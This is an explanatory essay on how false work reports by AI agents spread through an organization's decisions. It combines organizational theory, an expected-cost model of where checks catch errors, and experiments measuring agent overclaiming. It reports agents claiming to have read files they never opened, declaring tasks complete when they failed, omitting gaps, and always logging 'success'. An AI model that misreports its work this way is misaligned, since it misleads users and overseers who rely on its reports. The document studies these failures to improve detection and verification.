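# How false reports by AI agents spread through an organization's decisions

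## How an agent's report becomes a basis for other people's decisions

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Companies use them to write software, answer customers, move data and work through queues of requests. When a task ends, the agent normally reports what it did, and people who were not watching rely on that report. A manager might use it to plan the next week, or a colleague might build on the work. If the report is false, these decisions are based on something that never happened, and the people making them may have no contact with anyone who could have noticed. Research on this problem combines recent experiments on AI agents with a much older theory of how organizations pass information along.

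### What an agent does and what it reports

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or calling another program. The surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop usually ends when the model writes a closing message. A log can hold everything that passed through the loop. Researchers call this log the transcript or trajectory, and it is the closest thing to a record of what the agent did.

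A report is any statement an agent makes about its own work that others may rely on. Reports include the agent's closing message, progress updates, notes on closed tickets, summaries of code changes, messages to customers, and notes left for the next agent.

Reading the agent's log would use up much of the time that delegation saved, so most people read the report instead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers hand off a task, come back to a report, and use it to decide what to inspect and what to accept. An agent that resumes a job in a fresh session similarly depends on whatever records the earlier session left. Some readers cannot check the underlying records at all. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has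 updated the reservation and refunded $686, when the airline's database, which the customer cannot query, shows neither change.

The first report a person reads may already be second-hand, because many agents now delegate parts of a job to subagents and then report on the whole. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

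### What counts as a false report

A report is false if it contradicts the record of the agent's actions or the state of the system the agent worked on. False reports take a few overlapping forms.

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues give the plainest example, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened.

A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the final state of the system shows that it failed, as in the airline refund. It need not contain an overclaim, because an agent can do the work it describes without fixing the problem. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that this ensured they would exist. It had made the edit, but the routine discarded every block of database commands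 it received because each block began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back.

An omission leaves out that the work is incomplete, without claiming that it is complete. Such a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader assumes it covers what they asked for. Someone who requests a review of forty files, and receives one that mentions no gap, will think that all forty were reviewed. The log shows that they weren't, and the agent did nothing to prevent the mistake. Smyth and colleagues therefore classify both omissions and overclaims as "misleading".

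An agent can also fail and report it truthfully, which Advani calls honest failure. For example, it writes that it cannot apply a change, or passes the customer to a human. Yang and colleagues point out that a report's truth is separate from the task's success, since an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately or give a wrong account of a task that went well. A wrong account of a successful task does no immediate harm, but the reader cannot distinguish it from a harmful false report.

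Factual errors about the world also fall outside the definition. If an agent writes that a supplier will stop supporting a product in March, but the true date is June, someone would have to check outside sources to find the mistake. Smyth and colleagues make the same distinction. Researchers judge a hallucination (the usual word for a model's inventions) against the input or knowledge of the world, but they can check an overclaim against the agent's tool records, which were already available to the agent.

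This definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers both careless summaries and attempts to deceive. That would be a serious fault for some purposes, because predicting when an agent will do it again, or whether it would evade a monitor, requires knowing why it happened. Intent matters much less for tracing the consequences, since a manager who relies on the claim is equally wrong either way. Intent is also hard to establish, because the log can show whether a check ran but rarely what the model was trying to do.

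Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled. They count as unfaithful both false claims and claims that go beyond what the records support but haven't been shown to be false, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower.

### A ticket that ends in a deletion

Suppose a company has an agent copy its customer records to a new database. Some records fail to copy because the new database rejects their format, and the error messages are in the agent's log. The agent never compares the two databases, but it closes the ticket with "all records copied and checked". The claim about copying is a false success, and the claim about checking is an overclaim.

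The team lead, who has a long queue of tickets, reads this one and writes "migration done" in the weekly update. The project dashboard takes its status from the update and turns green. Another team, responsible for storage costs, sees the green status and schedules deletion of the old database, which holds the only copies of the records that failed to migrate.

A decision chain is the sequence of people, agents and systems from a report to the action that relies on it. A handover is a step in the chain at which someone or something reads the report and passes it on. The migration's decision chain has two handovers, one at the team lead and one at the dashboard, and both change the report without any bad faith.

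The most visible change is that the report gets shorter as people pass it on. Five words are cut to two, "migration done", and then replaced by a status colour. The first word to go is "checked", which could have led a sceptical reader to ask how the migration was checked.

Qualifications are lost in the same way. The agent's ticket had none, but if it had said "all records copied except those with format errors, listed below", a busy team lead could naturally have summarized that as "migration done" too. A handover can therefore turn a true report into a false statement, so anyone tracing an error back to its origin has to consider that the agent's report may have been correct.

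Reports also get merged. The weekly update covers a dozen projects, and the dashboard may show one status light for several of them. Someone looking at the light cannot tell which claims it depends on, or that one of them came from a single sentence in a ticket.

The change in who appears to vouch for the claim probably matters most to the storage team. An agent signed the ticket and the team lead signed the update, but nobody signed the dashboard, which makes it look like the company's own view. An engineer who would have double-checked the agent's ticket may not think to double-check the team lead's update, even though the team lead added only a name and no new evidence.

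Finally, a colour or a status field cannot show that a task mostly succeeded, and it may carry less information than its readers think. Advani examined published results from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as shopping and payments in which agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. For these agents, a dashboard built on that field would show only that the agent had stopped.

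*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related effect inside software, where one component of an agent system passes its output to the next. The receiving component needs something definite, such as one query, one command or one filled-in field, so a choice the first component made confidently looks the same as one that was nearly a tie. The next component then uses the output as a premise, meaning a statement taken as given when deciding something else. The paper calls this confidence laundering, because the definite form of a shaky decision is mistaken for evidence that somebody validated it. The paper deals with doubt that was present in an earlier component and got lost on the way. That fits an uncertain agent better than it fits the migration ticket, where the log held plain error messages, but a completed field looks just as validated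 in both cases.

### Uncertainty absorption

Organizations had this problem long before they had AI agents. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon named it uncertainty absorption, which occurs when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and pass on the inferences "instead of the evidence itself". *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) recounts the book's example, in which someone turns a mass of questionnaires into statistical tables and the rest of the organization sees only the tables.

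According to March and Simon, the recipient of a message can test only whether it looks plausible, is consistent with itself and agrees with other messages. Beyond that, the recipient "must, by and large, repose his confidence in the editing process", and can interpret the message only by knowing the source and its biases.

The storage team is in a worse position. Its green light agrees with the weekly update and the closed ticket because all three come from the same sentence. The only source the team knows of is the team lead. A manager may learn over years of working with someone that this colleague says "done" when the work is nearly done, but the storage team cannot make the same adjustment for an agent it does not know was involved.

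People in an organization generally can't avoid passing on conclusions without the evidence. A storage team that reread the log behind every green light would be doing other teams' work as well as its own. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) restates March and Simon's explanation that attention, memory and reasoning capacity are limited, so no individual can process everything relevant, and organizations cope by dividing problems up and sending each person only some of the information. The paper extends the point to AI agents, which can take in only so much text at once. Simon made a similar observation in a passage of *Administrative Behavior* quoted in the essay *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations*. He wrote that almost no decision in an organization is one person's task, and that its components trace back through channels of communication to many people.

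George Huber's 1982 review, *Organizational Information Systems*, describes four processes that organizations apply to messages. To reduce load, they route each message to the few units that need it and summarize it while trying to keep its meaning. Delay and modification occur because people have discretion in handling messages. Delay often helps because it lets urgent matters go first. Modification, Huber's term for a change in meaning, can be unconscious or well-intended. The team lead who dropped "checked" was summarizing, as the job requires, but the summary also happened to remove the part of the claim that was easiest to test.

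The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who took up Simon's work, offers a reason why such statements are hard to dislodge once accepted. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, explains Luhmann's view that organizations can get certain decisions accepted as fairly stable premises for later ones, and that rejecting a decision inside an organization takes another decision. Luhmann mainly had rules, reporting lines and appointments in mind, but the same asymmetry applies to a report as minor as "migration done". A storage engineer who doubts the report has to hold up the deletion and answer for the delay, while an engineer without doubts has to do nothing.

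False reports by agents differ in one respect from what March and Simon described in 1958. In their account, someone condenses evidence into a conclusion that the evidence more or less supports, and the reader can't tell how well. When an agent's report is false, the evidence contradicts the conclusion, and absorption hides that contradiction. However, a company can keep an agent's log, and anyone with access can open it later, which nobody can do with a subordinate's memory. The error messages from the migration are still in the log on the day of the deletion, and someone who checked could find them.

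### Distance, elapsed time and dependent decisions

Distance is the number of handovers between a report and an action that relies on it. The distance in the migration is two, because the storage team acts on the report and does not pass it on. If the team lead had read the ticket and immediately deleted the old database, the distance would have been zero.

Distance is separate from elapsed time. The storage team might schedule the deletion for the same evening or for the end of the quarter, and the distance would be two in both cases. A chain made up entirely of agents could go through ten handovers in minutes. Distance is also separate from the number of dependent decisions. Based on the same approval, finance might cancel the licence for the old system and the support desk might switch its lookup tool to the new one. Those two decisions and the deletion would all be at distance two.

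The time before a false report is discovered, the number of decisions based on it, and the number of times it is handed over tend to rise together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another. A false report discovered late may be harder to correct because the backups have expired, because there are three decisions to undo instead of one, or because the people relying on it don't know where the claim came from or whom to ask. The first difficulty comes from the delay, the second from the number of decisions, and only the third from the handovers.

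The questions, then, are where in the chain people or systems catch false reports and where they make them worse. Both can happen at the same handover, since any reader who might leave out a detail might also check the log. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of how uncertainty travels through systems built on language models, cites early work suggesting that the pattern of communication can amplify, damp or distort what a signal conveys, depending on who receives it, how they pass it on and how much weight it gets when someone combines it with others. The review calls this evidence preliminary, and finds the evidence on what institutions do with such signals even thinner. It covers signals of uncertainty, which are closely related to false reports but not the same.

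The other question is whether a false report does more harm the further it travels, and if so why. Handovers add to the harm only if they make it less likely that anyone catches the false report before an action that is hard to undo, or if they put it in front of more people who will act on it. In the migration, correcting the ticket an hour after the agent closed it means copying some records again, while after the deletion there may be nothing left to copy. That increase in harm comes from the deletion, and a hasty team lead could have done the same damage by acting directly on the agent's report. A false report can also pass through twenty handovers and end up on a slide that nobody acts on.

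## A model of where false reports are caught and what they cost

The harm a false report does depends on who catches it and what it takes by then to repair the damage. A simple model of expected cost combines these two factors. It also shows how much of the claim that false reports cost more the further they travel follows from arithmetic alone, and how much depends on facts about the organization.

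### Expected cost along a decision chain

Suppose a false report passes through stages 1 to n before someone acts on it. A stage is any point at which a person or program reads the report and could recognize it as false. The catch probability d(i) is the chance that stage i catches a false report that has reached it. If stage i catches the report, the organization incurs a correction cost C(i). If no stage catches it, the action goes ahead and causes a loss L.

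Stage 3 can only catch a report that stages 1 and 2 both missed, so its correction cost counts in proportion to the chance of two misses followed by a catch. Adding up all the stages and the loss gives:

```
expected cost = d(1) C(1)
              + (1 - d(1)) d(2) C(2)
              + (1 - d(1)) (1 - d(2)) d(3) C(3)
              + ...
              + (1 - d(1)) (1 - d(2)) ... (1 - d(n)) L
```

In the migration, a false ticket led a storage team to schedule the old database for deletion. Suppose three readers could stop the deletion: the team lead who reads the ticket, a project office that reviews the weekly update before the dashboard changes, and the storage team.

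The numbers in this model are invented. The team lead catches 40% of false reports, and correcting one then costs $50, because the agent only has to copy the missing records again. The project office catches 20% of those that reach it, at a cost of $500 each, because the team has moved on and someone has to reopen the job. The storage team catches 10% of the rest, at a cost of $5,000 each, because by then other teams have spent weeks working with incomplete records. If nobody catches a false report, the company loses $50,000.

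Catches by the team lead add 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the expected cost, those by the project office add 0.6 × 0.2 × 500 = 60, and those by the storage team add 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 240. All three readers miss the report 43.2% of the time, and the resulting deletion adds 21,600. The expected cost of a false report is therefore 21,920, and nearly all of it comes from the deletion.

| Change to the chain | Chance that the deletion goes ahead | Expected cost |
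|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.2% | 21,920 |
| Team lead catches 70% | 21.6% | 10,985 |
| Storage team catches 40% | 28.8% | 15,440 |
| Storage team catches 55% | 21.6% | 12,200 |
| Project office catches nothing | 54.0% | 27,320 |
| Project office catches 90% | 5.4% | 3,020 |

Catching an extra 30 percentage points of false reports lowers the expected cost more when the team lead does it than when the storage team does, mostly because it removes a larger share of the team lead's misses. Going from 40% to 70% halves the number of false reports that the team lead misses, while going from 10% to 40% cuts the storage team's misses by only a third. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of checking early. If the storage team also halved its misses, by catching 55%, the expected cost would be 12,200. That is 1,215 more than when the team lead halves its misses, and this difference is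 the cost of catching the report late in the example.

### Shared-source checks

The project office can catch a false report only if it has something to compare the report with. If it reads only the team lead's summary, it also misses every false report the team lead missed, and the expected cost rises to 27,320.

Checks like these, which look independent but all rest on the same original report, are shared-source checks, and they are easy to overrate. Someone who measured the project office's good record of spotting inconsistent updates could in good faith put its catch probability at 20%. But the catch probability in the model applies only to false reports that the team lead has already accepted and tidied up, and the office catches none of those. With the 20% estimate, the company would believe that the deletion goes ahead 43% of the time, when the true figure is 54%. If the storage team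 also relied on the green status alone, the deletion would go ahead 60% of the time and the expected cost would be 30,020, the same as if the team lead were the only reader.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives a limit that suggests how little extra reviewers can add. It studies how to find which step of a long process caused a bad result, in factories and in AI reasoning. Running the process several times from the same point gives more information, but runs with correlated outcomes repeat much of it. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, no number of runs gives more information than 1/ρ independent ones. If reviewers behave like runs, which is only a loose analogy, a correlation of 0.5 means that ten sign-offs give less information than two independent ones. Reviewers who have all read the same sentence are probably closer to a correlation of 1, where any number of them gives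 only as much information as one.

A state check avoids this problem because it examines the system itself. The project office could count the records in both databases, which requires no special knowledge of the agent or the team lead. If that caught 90% of the false reports that reached the office, the expected cost would drop to 3,020. The office would gain far more from access to the databases than from reading the update more carefully.

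### Why the cost might grow, and why it might not

Suppose that correcting a false report costs 500 at every stage, and that acting on it also does 500 worth of damage. The expected cost is then 500, regardless of the chain's length or the catch probabilities. In the migration example, costs rise tenfold from stage to stage because the numbers were invented that way, so anyone who applies the model to a real chain has to justify that growth.

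Rearranging the formula shows where the growth enters. The company pays at least 50 for every false report. If the team lead misses it, the bill goes up by 450, to the project office's 500. If the project office misses it as well, the bill goes up by another 4,500, and if the storage team does too, by another 45,000. Weighting each increase by its probability gives the same total as before:

```
50 + 0.6 × 450 + 0.48 × 4,500 + 0.432 × 45,000 = 21,920
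```

A missed check therefore matters only to the extent that the costs after it are higher than the costs before it.

A false report takes more work to correct the later it is caught, partly because more decisions have come to depend on it and the correction has to undo them all. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this in *When Should Users Check?*, which looks at people supervising AI agents. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. These people repeatedly checked the result, looked for the step that went wrong, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it, so a later check left more to redo. The researchers used this pattern to calculate when an agent should pause for confirmation, then had 48 people try both the pauses and a single check at the end. The pauses cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.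 The saving was modest, and it came from tasks that people could simply repeat.

Evidence also gets lost. The storage team may have no access to the agent's log, or the log may have expired. Someone who later notices a missing customer record sees only the gap and has to trace it back to the migration. In Emadi's analysis, the information a final result provides about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. In one example, a chip factory has 50 production stages and runs a final test on 10,000 finished wafers. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal from the stage before, the test can be used to assess stages up to about 47 steps back, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. At 90%, the limit is 72 steps, and the final test is enough. Unlike a wafer, a decision chain can have a stored log, which lets a reader check the first step directly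 without this loss of information.

People also forget. An hour after accepting the ticket, the team lead remembers which records looked odd, but three months later someone has to reconstruct that. This extra work comes from the passage of time, and there would be just as much of it if the team lead had never passed the report on.

The last reason is that irreversible actions, such as the deletion, turn an easy repair into a difficult or impossible one in a single step.

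Sometimes none of these reasons applies. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has updated a help page. Whoever opens the page next sees the old text and asks for the update, which takes ten minutes whether it happens the same day or a year later. A late correction also takes no more work than an early one if the company keeps backups and logs and few people build on the result. Waiting can even save effort if the company cancels the project before anyone uses the result, because the false report then does no harm and nobody needs to correct it.

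Later stages may also catch more than earlier ones. A storage engineer about to delete a database has a better reason to count records than a team lead with thirty tickets to close. Warning signs also accumulate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* quotes an article based on 14 studies of status reporting, which concluded that complex IT projects usually fail "only after numerous warning signs". If the catch probabilities at successive stages of the migration were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the expected cost would be 23,135. This is only about 6% more than with the strongest check first, because the deletion is equally likely to go ahead in both cases.

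### Evidence from late software defects

The closest data on whether errors cost more to fix the later they are caught concern software defects. In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published a now well-known curve, based on data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, that showed the cost of fixing a defect rising steeply with each phase of a project. Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design, having added the word "often" to an earlier version of the rule. For small, noncritical systems they gave a ratio closer to 5 to 1. They also noted that good architecture can make the rise less steep even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small modules.

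The usual explanation is similar to the point about dependent decisions. Steve McConnell, a writer on software engineering, argued that one small early mistake can spoil a lot of later work. Changing a sentence in a specification may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and manuals.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the evidence for this effect. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work, and they found only nine sources based on real project data. One widely used table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only Boehm's was backed by actual data. Some of the real data also showed only a small effect. At NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project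 and 1.5 hours late in it.

They then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The time to fix a defect covered noticing it, preparing the fix and checking it. The median times, in minutes, were as follows.

| Defect arose in | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
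|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Menzies and colleagues found only one statistically distinct increase in the time to fix defects in the dataset. For defects that arose in planning, the median rose from 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 in unit testing, far less than a hundredfold. They concluded that it is not a general law that defects take longer to fix when found later, though this may hold for some projects.

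The data are stronger evidence against a steep curve than against a gentle one. In all four rows, the median fix time is 1.4 to 2.5 times as long at integration testing, where developers first combine their code with other people's, as at the earliest check. But fix times varied so much that the researchers could not distinguish increases of this size from noise. The slowest fixes also took longer at later stages. For defects in requirements, 90% of fixes took at most 42 minutes at the first review, compared with 126 minutes in system testing.

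The sample is also favourable. Every project used the Team Software Process, in which teams plan closely, review their own work with checklists and inspect each other's. Two of the researchers worked at the institute that developed the method. The projects were mostly small, and the analysis ignored how serious each defect was. The data stop before delivery, so the study cannot test Boehm and Basili's ratio for problems found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and ways of working may have made late changes cheap, in which case Boehm's curve could have been right for the large systems of the 1970s.

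That suggestion applies fairly well to false reports. How much work a late correction takes depends on how easily the organization can change what it has already done, so a late discovery is less of a problem for a company with backups, version control and stored logs. Boehm's curve, in which errors take far more effort to fix the later they are found, did not appear in 171 software projects, so it would be a mistake to assume that false reports follow it.

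The measurements carry over less well. Project phases differ from handovers because a defect can go through all of them within one team. The study also counted only developers' working time, not the harm a defect did while it was in place, and with false reports that harm can be most of the cost. If correction costs in the migration were flat at 50, as the study might suggest, the expected cost would fall from 21,920 to about 21,628, or just over 1%. The loss from the deletion would stay the same, and the data from the 171 projects end before any loss of that kind could occur.

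The advice also changes if the correction cost stays flat until one large loss. The expected cost then depends only on the chance that every check fails, so the order of the checks doesn't matter. A strong check just before the deletion is worth as much as an equally strong check on the ticket. If Boehm's curve applied, the check on the ticket would be worth more.

### What an average hides

Managers who oversee agents rarely follow individual reports. They see totals, which can make a concentrated problem look mild.

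Suppose agents close 1,000 tickets in a month and 50 of the closures are false. The dashboard shows a rate of 5%, which a manager might accept for routine work. But if 100 of the tickets were hard and 40 of the false closures were among them, the rate is 40% for hard tickets and 1.1% for the other 900. A manager who assumes any closure is 95% likely to be right greatly overestimates the reliability of the hard closures and underestimates that of the rest. If someone has time to recheck 100 tickets, a random sample will include about five false closures, while the hard tickets include 40.

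The average can also improve while the problem grows. If the company gives its agents another 1,000 easy tickets the next month and both rates stay the same, false closures rise from 50 to about 61, but the rate on the dashboard falls to 3.1%. These figures assume that someone has found and counted the false closures. A dashboard based on the agents' own status field would show 1,000 tickets closed and no false closures.

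The consequences of software defects are similarly concentrated. Boehm and Basili report that about 20% of defects cause about 80% of avoidable rework. In an analysis of nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. Whether false reports are as concentrated is an open question, but if they are, an average rate is a poor guide to expected cost. For example, the dashboard counts fifty false closures on help pages the same as fifty on database migrations.

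### Misjudged status and misreported status

A report can be false because the reporter misjudged the situation or because they knowingly misdescribed it. *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) models these as separate stages in a project manager's status report. The manager first judges how the project is going, and may misjudge it, then reports that judgement, and may slant it. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses the same division, calling the misjudgement "error", the slant "bias", and their combined effect "distortion". It finds that distortion can make the reported status very different from the true one, and that the amount of distortion depends heavily on the bias.

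This example uses invented numbers to show how misjudgement and false reporting combine. A manager whose project is in trouble misjudges it as healthy 20% of the time, and always reports it as healthy in those cases. The other 80% of the time, the manager sees the trouble but still reports the project as healthy in 30% of cases. The project is therefore reported as healthy 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the time. Perfect judgement alone would lower that to 30%, and fully candid reporting alone would lower it to 20%.

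*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarizes research suggesting that project managers slant about 60% of their status reports on high-risk IT projects, with two optimistic slants for every pessimistic one. About 40% of the reports would therefore be too optimistic. These figures are informed estimates from a simulation that drew on a handful of risk experts and 56 project managers, not counts of false reports.

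Whether a false report is a misreport or a misjudgement determines which check can catch it. The migration agent's log contained error messages, so comparing the ticket with the log would have exposed the false report. When Yang and colleagues' coding agent added a database routine that silently did nothing, the log matched the report, because the agent really had made the edit. Only checking the database could have revealed the failure. Comparing the report with the log catches misreporting but misses many misjudgements, while checking the state of the system can catch both. The log is also an imperfect record of what an agent judged to be true, because it shows which error messages the agent received but not how the agent interpreted them.

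The two stages also repeat at every handover. The team lead can misread a careful ticket, then write a weekly update that sounds more positive than what they believe. Replacing the agent with a perfectly accurate one would still leave the error and bias from the rest of the chain.

Checking can change how people report. Keil and colleagues conducted 118 interviews about nine IT projects in one US state, all subject to an oversight board. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive. In the model, a new check only raises the probability of catching a false report, but in these projects extra scrutiny could also produce more misreporting. The people who pass on an AI agent's reports can resent scrutiny in the same way, even if the agent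 does not.

### Where to put the checks

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they decide where along a production line to inspect, which operations researchers have studied since the 1960s. Every inspection costs money, but a missed defect costs more. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) surveys this research. Inspecting after every workstation minimizes scrap and rework but takes staff, equipment, floor space and time. With too few inspections, workers spend effort on items that are already defective, and some of those items reach customers. Repairs often cost more further along the line, and many of the models in the survey include a penalty for defects that reach customers, which corresponds to the loss L.

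The expected-cost formula leaves out the cost of checking, which a company bears for true reports as well as false ones. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when a stronger check is worthwhile in a chain of AI agents. The check's extra cost must be no more than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance that the incoming work is already wrong and by the extra share of those errors that the check removes. The rule also reduces the benefit to account for the chance that the next step fails anyway, in which case the check saves nothing.

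The value of a better check depends heavily on the rate of false reports. In the migration, raising the team lead's catch probability from 40% to 70% saves 10,935 per false report. Suppose all 1,000 tickets had the migration's stakes. At the average false-report rate of 5%, the better check is worth about 547 per ticket, so a manager who looked only at the average would buy it for every ticket at 200 each. But it is worth 4,374 on each of the 100 hard tickets and only about 120 on each of the other 900, where it would cost more than it saved. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* finds a comparable pattern for factory lines with fallible inspectors. The best policy at each stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another.

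Inspectors also reject good items by mistake. Shetwan and colleagues note that some models allow for this as well as for missed defects, which are usually the more serious error. If 50 of 1,000 ticket closures are false, a check that wrongly flags 5% of the true ones raises about 48 false alarms. Even if it caught every false closure, about half of its alarms would be mistaken, and a busy team might stop responding to them.

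A check on incoming work also can't catch errors introduced later. *Verification Allocation* includes a formula for a long chain in which each step can add errors and passes on those it inherits. If each step spoils 5% of sound work and nobody checks, all of the work is eventually wrong. If a check at every step removes half of the inherited errors, the share of work that is wrong settles at about 9.5%. If it removes 90% of them, the share settles at about 5.5%. No check on inherited errors can bring the share below the 5% that each step adds. Decision chains face the same problem because a handover can turn a true report into a false statement, and a check on the original ticket would come too early to catch that.

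*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the best interval between checks for an agent that has to redo everything since the last check when it finds an error. The interval grows with the square root of the effort per check divided by the error rate. If a check takes as much effort as one step of work, and 1% of steps go wrong, the agent should check roughly every ten steps. If a check takes four times as much effort, the agent should check about half as often. The rule applies only if each check takes some fixed effort, such as getting access to a database before running a query. If the effort is purely proportional to the amount of work under review, as it might be for someone reading a log line by line, waiting saves nothing and the agent should check after every step.

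Evenly spaced checks are a sensible default if all parts of the chain are alike, because Emadi proves that they give the best worst case when every stage blurs the signal equally. Emadi also proves that checks should otherwise be closest together where information is lost fastest, which in a decision chain probably means around the handovers that shorten or merge reports. Shetwan and colleagues note that in factories the number of undetected defects is harder to determine where several lines join, because it depends on every incoming line. A single status light for a dozen projects has the same weakness, so a check is likely to be more useful just before reports are merged than afterward.

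*Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that injects faults into an agent workflow to find the steps where errors do the most damage, then places its checks there. It checks selectively because the extra model calls for verification can raise time and cost by as much as 53.2 times on coding tasks. The system also lets later steps start while a check is still running, and rolls them back if the check fails. This is a practical way for a company to avoid delays, as long as it can undo the later steps.

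An inspector on a production line can usually examine the item itself, while a reader in a decision chain has only a description of it. Many of the models in Shetwan and colleagues' survey assume that inspection is error-free. That is a strong assumption even for metal parts, and it would be badly wrong for a project office that sees only a summary.

Production lines also tend to process every item, whereas most closed tickets never lead to anything irreversible. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tickets end in a deletion, and a record count costs 200. Counting records when the agent closes each ticket would cost 200,000, because nobody knows yet which tickets will lead to a deletion, so all 1,000 need a count. Counting them just before each deletion would cost 2,000. Even if four of the ten reports were false, and each late correction cost 5,000, the total would be 22,000. The storage team could run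 the count without knowing that an agent had done the migration.

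## Experiments on whether agents' first reports are true

How useful it is to check agents' reports depends on how often the reports are false. Researchers can measure this in experiments by comparing a full log of the agent's actions with its final report. The rate of false reports varies widely with the problem the agent faces, such as tedious work, a broken tool or an instruction that rewards good news.

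### Reviews that skipped files

In OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a check of a cloud configuration, a go/no-go decision on a software release, a review of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. The collections contain 100 to 519 files, and each fits in the context window of any of the commercial models, so a lack of room would not explain skipped files. The prompts are neutral and include a request to describe the scope of the review.

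The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents, which is a generous standard, especially for long files. A language model judge then compared each brief with the list of untouched files.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs produced a misleading brief. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Slightly more than half of all briefs, including those from complete reviews, were therefore misleading.

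Some overclaims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them. The omissions are harder to fault because the individual statements can be true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them.

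Models also differed in how they misled. When a review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 overclaimed 59% of the time and admitted the gap the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 overclaimed only 10% of the time but did not mention the gap in another 66% of cases. Counting only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than Claude Opus 5, although a larger share of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

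The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and reached the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading brief was an overclaim or an omission, so the total of 80.4% is more reliable than the split between the two.

### What the reader of a false review misses

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. This let them measure what a reader would fail to learn from each kind of brief.

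| Review | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The reviews that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these reviews came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their readers could see that more checking was needed. One Claude Opus 5 brief listed a group of 113 unread proofs as its main gap, so a colleague could have started with those.

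A reader who believes that a review was complete treats the lack of a reported defect as evidence that the defect isn't there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system contains a particular defect, and that agents never report defects that aren't there. If an agent touches every file and doesn't mention the defect, the missed-defect rates above imply that the chance falls to 3.5%. If the agent only claimed to have read everything, the chance falls to 6.1%. If the agent never saw all the lines needed to recognize the defect, the chance stays at about 9.8%, because agents reported such defects only 1.8% of the time. The reader can't tell these cases apart and will assume the first.

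One of the defects planted in the work-planning task was a backup job that reported success while it was failing. Grok-4.6 opened 106 of the 519 files, wrote that it had read all of them, and missed the record that described the failing backup. A team relying on that brief would have had to recognize that both the job's success report and Grok-4.6's claim to have read every file were false before fixing its backups.

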